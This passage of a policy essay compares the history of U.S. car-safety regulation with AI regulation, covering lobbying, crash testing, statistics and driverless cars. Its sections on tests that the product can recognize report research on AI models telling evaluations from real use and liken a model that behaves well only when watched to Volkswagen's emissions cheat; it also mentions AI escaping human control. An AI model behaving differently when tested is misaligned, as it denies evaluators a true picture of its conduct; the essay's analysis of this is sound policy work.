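The *Los Angeles Times* column on regulation also argues that law nearly always arrives late. A court stopped hydraulic gold mining in California only after it had wrecked the Sacramento Valley, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 crash. Pike thinks AI hasn't yet had the kind of disaster that forces a change, which he compares to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

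The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic were scandals on a smaller scale. They led to an unenforceable White House accord and may yet lead to further action. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning about the danger, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar pressed for a bill to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported.

In 1966 the scandal over GM's detectives strengthened a law that was already on its way after ten years of hearings by Roberts. The European Union and California passed AI laws before any such scandal, but California's mostly requires companies to publish what they do. Nader is pessimistic about anything stronger. He says in Democracy Now!'s *Ralph Nader on Trump's “Entrenching Dictatorship”* (2025) that about a thousand people around the country won the car safety law with evidence and no campaign money, and that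 "none of that can be done today."

Laura MacCleery, who has worked on regulation, including car safety, for 25 years, says in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026) that more than 150 lobbyists worked to weaken Colorado's AI law, which lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments. She also objects to a White House plan that would bar states from regulating AI without creating a federal regulator. The 1966 Act also overrode the states, but only where a federal standard on the same subject was in force, so a state could regulate door latches until a federal rule covered them.

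In 1966 the carmakers wanted the states to remain their main regulators, while many AI companies now want to take that role away from the states. The cynical explanation is that each industry preferred whichever government would regulate it less. But AI companies have a reasonable complaint, since state legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI proposals in 2026, and fifty sets of rules for training a model would be hard to follow.

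Like carmakers before the 1966 law, AI developers have funded research when Congress took an interest in their industry. Carmakers gave the University of Michigan $10 million in the year of Ribicoff's first hearings, worth roughly $100 million today. In 2023, as Congress began holding hearings on AI, four developers and several philanthropists set up a research fund of a little over $10 million.

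Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that Meta's experiments in self-regulation, from about 2018, were meant mostly to prevent government scrutiny. Supporters of self-regulation acknowledge this motive. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which recommends the practice, quotes a law professor who says companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention." The Michigan institute produced good research regardless of its donors' motives, so a donor's self-interest is less a reason to dismiss a grant than to ask whether the grant replaces regulation.

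### Companies that ask for rules

Carmakers at first wanted no federal law, whereas Amodei has asked for "more serious and binding regulation" on the model of cars, airplanes and drugs. He told an interviewer that nobody had elected him or Altman. According to Fortune, Anthropic gave $20 million, nearly twice the size of the 2023 research fund, to a political committee that supports AI regulation and opposes committees backed by OpenAI's investors. No carmaker spent money to elect supporters of the 1966 Act.

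Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in which a malevolent god offers a gift that will make life more pleasant in exchange for a thousand young lives a year. Nearly all of Calabresi's students refused, and he then asked them how the gift differed from the car. People accepted cars partly because nobody put the offer to them that way. GM feared that talk of casualties would hurt sales, while AI companies bring up the casualties themselves.

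Critics suspect that AI companies want rules they have designed. The history of cars supports this suspicion, since by the summer of 1966 the car industry was also asking for mandatory standards, along with a large role for a commission it expected to influence. The parallel over antitrust law is even closer. In 1966 Ford's John Bugas blamed antitrust law for keeping carmakers from sharing safety information, and Khan now objects that Amodei wants an antitrust exemption so that AI companies can slow down together.

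Amodei's request has a stronger legal basis than Bugas's excuse. Sharing the design of a door latch doesn't reduce competition much, but competitors who agree to delay their products come close to doing what antitrust law exists to prevent. A company can also want rules for honest reasons and still benefit from them. *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* (Keller, 2017) quotes a newspaper interview in which Robert Lutz, a former GM executive who disliked Nader, said he liked federal standards because everybody has to do something and nobody has to worry. An AI company that spends heavily on safety has the same worry about competitors who don't.

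AI companies' stated positions differ from those of carmakers in 1966, but they differ as much from one another. Altman wants lighter regulation, and Meta has refused to sign the European code. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) says Big Tech is celebrating a federal bill that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models.

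### Deaths that nobody can count yet

Cars killed 39,254 Americans in 2024, including 7,080 on foot, and have killed more than four million since 1899. Because crashes were so common, Cornell could compare people thrown from their cars with people who stayed inside in crashes of similar severity. Insurers had claims records on millions of cars. Every important result in crash research relied on injuries that had already happened.

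The worst harms that people fear from AI, such as a system permanently escaping human control, have not happened. No one can say how many deaths a given safeguard would prevent, so no one can show that a dollar of AI safety research is worth more than a dollar spent elsewhere. But reformers in the 1960s could compare spending with actual deaths. O'Shea cites figures from Nader's book showing that $166 went to research for every person killed on the road, only a quarter of it from industry, compared with $53,000 of safety work for each death in aviation. Carmakers spent 23 cents a car on safety research and about $700 a car on the annual model change.

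Those figures are consistent. At $166 for each of the 47,700 deaths in 1964, spending comes to $7.9 million. A quarter of that, at 23 cents a car, implies about 8.6 million cars, roughly a year's production. Blumenthal's total for 1965 was twice as large, probably because he counted more kinds of work, but either way spending per death was far lower than in aviation. For AI, critics have neither a reliable spending figure nor a number of deaths to divide it by.

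Pike thinks the attention to future systems is a mistake because AI has already done harm. He lists a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car, biased hiring software, financial fraud and a chatbot implicated in a child's suicide. Worrying about superhuman AI first, he writes, is "like debating self-driving cars before inventing seatbelts." Researchers could count many of these harms now, and a systematic record of them would be AI's closest equivalent to Cornell's punch cards.

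A record of chatbot injuries wouldn't reveal much about a model that deceives its makers. Near misses might reveal more. The 2026 incidents were near misses, and outsiders could study the agents' messages afterward, much as DeHaven studied people who survived falls. Engineers can learn from survivors when most accidents leave some. If the worst AI accident left no one able to correct the mistake, waiting for data would be a poor plan. This is the main reason people worried about such accidents want the research done early.

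### The body stays the same

Engineers can still use the results of Wayne State's skull fracture experiments from the 1950s, because findings about human tolerance to impact stay true. Crash research could therefore accumulate even when it was slow and badly funded.

AI models change within months. A study of how one model behaves may be out of date before a journal publishes it, and the next model may be able to do things that nobody tested for. NHTSA took 21 years to require a better crash-test dummy. Even if a regulator approved an AI test in less than two years, the test might by then measure the wrong thing.

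Frequent new models only partly set AI apart from cars, since carmakers also changed their models every year. The federal standards survived because most of them set a level of performance and left the design to the manufacturer. A rule that a company must be able to shut down its AI model would work the same way for any model. California has asked experts how to verify such a mechanism, according to decadeseven. Some research results should also last. Anthropic's finding that training on flawed tasks makes a model more willing to do harm concerns a training method, so other developers could check it on later models. The field is too young for anyone to know how long such findings will stay true.

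AI companies also have a commercial reason to do safety research that carmakers lacked for crash research. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is both safer and easier to sell, whereas a collapsing steering column helps a driver only in a crash. This incentive makes outright neglect less likely, but it tends to direct research toward faults customers notice. GM spent freely on testing brakes, which drivers use every day. If AI companies follow this pattern, they will neglect faults that stay hidden in ordinary use, such as a model's ability to recognize a test. Some AI safety work also speeds up AI development, while padding a dashboard did not make a car faster.

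### What a pass shows

The federal frontal crash test covers a narrow set of conditions, but physics lets us generalize from a pass. A car that protects its driver at 30 mph will almost certainly do so at 25, because the same metal has less energy to absorb. The limits on the dummy's readings are also at least loosely connected to injury, because researchers based them on experiments that broke skulls.

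AI evaluations, the tests that developers and outsiders run on models, lack two advantages of crash tests. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another, and testers have no physical laws for predicting from the wordings it refused which similar ones it will also refuse. They also have no curve for converting a score on a deception test into a probability of real harm.

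Evaluators can still estimate how often a model misbehaves by running the same kind of task many times. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it does a task 1,000 times without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. So a clean record on that test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. Checking for a rare fault that matters takes a much larger test or some other kind of evidence.

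The Sixth Circuit's demand that a test give identical results under identical conditions would also be hard to meet for AI. Most AI systems choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer and then an unsafe one. A regulator could limit the failure rate over many runs, which can be measured repeatably within a margin of error. But it would also have to specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts as exactly as NHTSA eventually specified the crash-test dummy.

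Tests of what a model can do are harder to interpret than tests of how it usually behaves. If a model fails to break into a computer, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to prompt it. Crash tests don't have this problem, because the way a car crumples doesn't depend on instructions from the testers.

### Tests that the product can recognize

Some SUVs protected only the driver in IIHS's narrow frontal crash test because engineers had designed them for that test, but those cars behaved the same way on the road as in the laboratory. A driver who clipped a tree got the protection that the rating indicated, and only the untested passenger side was weak.

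In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference between test and road emissions by putting instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

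AI models can also recognize tests, even though no engineer wrote software for that purpose. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model they examined, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could often tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human judges and 50 percent for guessing. Newer models are probably better at it.

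A model may recognize a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But evaluators who see good behavior from a model that knows it is being watched have learned little about how it behaves unwatched, which is what they wanted to know. In this respect such a model is more like the Volkswagen than the SUV, because its good behavior may not carry over outside the test, even in the situations the test covered.

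A model that behaves differently when tested is also harder to catch than the Volkswagen. Investigators could find and read the carmaker's software, but nobody can yet reliably infer a model's habits from its billions of numerical settings. In principle, a company can still use the West Virginia method and check what its model does in real use, although the worst behavior may be too rare or too well hidden to show up.

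A model can also make the opposite error and mistake the real world for a test, which a crash dummy can't do. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were offline, so a model could reasonably treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise.

### The driverless-car argument

The strongest car example for lighter rules is driverless cars, which Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer discuss in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017 Congress considered two bills to set up a national framework for driverless cars. Unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups opposed them, and neither became law. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer don't blame all these deaths on the bills' opponents, but they think an earlier start would have saved many lives, and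 that AI laws could fill a similar "invisible graveyard" of preventable deaths.

On his radio program, Nader credited safety advocates, including Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter, with blocking what he called a terrible deregulatory bill. He had told the press in 2017 that the companies were promoting driverless cars because they expected car sales to decline, according to The Washington Times (2017).

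Frazier and Thierer are right that delay can kill. Their argument resembles the case against the delay in requiring airbags, a delay that very likely led to tens of thousands of deaths. But that delay came from withholding a rule, while the delay they criticize came, they say, from failing to remove existing rules.

But they overstate what anyone knew in 2017. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.19 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, so a fleet would have to drive roughly that far without one to show with any confidence that it is safer. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's driverless car project, had driven about 4 million miles on public roads by late 2017, with people on board ready to take over. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in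 Arizona, while its backup driver wasn't watching the road. Most of the evidence that the best driverless cars crash less than people do came later.

The likely number of lives is also smaller than 278,000. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reports that a new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let companies deploy as many as 90,000 driverless vehicles, up from 2,500 now. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, like a busy taxi, they would cover 4.5 billion miles, or about 0.14 percent of American driving. Ordinary cars would kill about 54 people over that distance, so even a perfect fleet of that size would save only about 54 lives a year. Saving thousands a year would take millions of cars, which nobody was able to build in 2018.

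The 2,500-vehicle limit applies only to vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, such as those without a steering wheel. Waymo has mostly used ordinary cars that keep their controls and need no exemption. Federal inaction therefore can't explain most of the slow spread of driverless cars, though state and city restrictions may explain more.

Frazier and Thierer reasonably reply that driverless cars improve with experience, so a slow start causes more deaths later than at first. They may be right. In February, a House subcommittee approved the new bill by only 12 votes to 11, and a rival Senate bill would confine driverless cars to the conditions their makers designed them for. *Reason* complains that neither side is using the safety data that could settle the argument.

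Road deaths can also be reduced without driverless cars. Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that better vehicles, roads, rules and policies could bring them close to zero without AI. That is optimistic, but Britain has achieved about a fifth of the American death rate per person with ordinary cars.

Britain's experience with speed limits in the 1930s is a better test of Andreessen's analogy than the red flag law. According to Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), the flag law concerned steam engines that might frighten horses, and Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first car. Britain abolished its speed limit for cars in 1931, and by 1934 cars were killing more than 7,000 people a year, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. In 1935 it introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in towns, and deaths fell by more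 than 10 percent within a year. Britain also made the driving test compulsory that year, so the speed limit can't explain the whole drop. People kept buying cars under the new rules.

DeBronkart's point holds up better against this than Andreessen's. No one in 1900 could have written the 1966 standards, because the knowledge behind them came from using cars. But use alone taught very little about surviving crashes. Somebody also had to collect the wreckage and pay for the analysis. Americans drove for half a century, and more than a million people died in crashes, before Cornell began matching injuries to parts of the car.

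The driverless-car argument also applies to AI only where the harm from mistakes stays small. Uber suspended its tests after Herzberg's death, and a bad fleet can be grounded in the same way after a few deaths, without affecting other traffic. Delaying AI that might help doctors find a drug sooner does the kind of harm that Frazier and Thierer describe. But their argument is a much weaker guide for a system that its makers might not be able to switch off.
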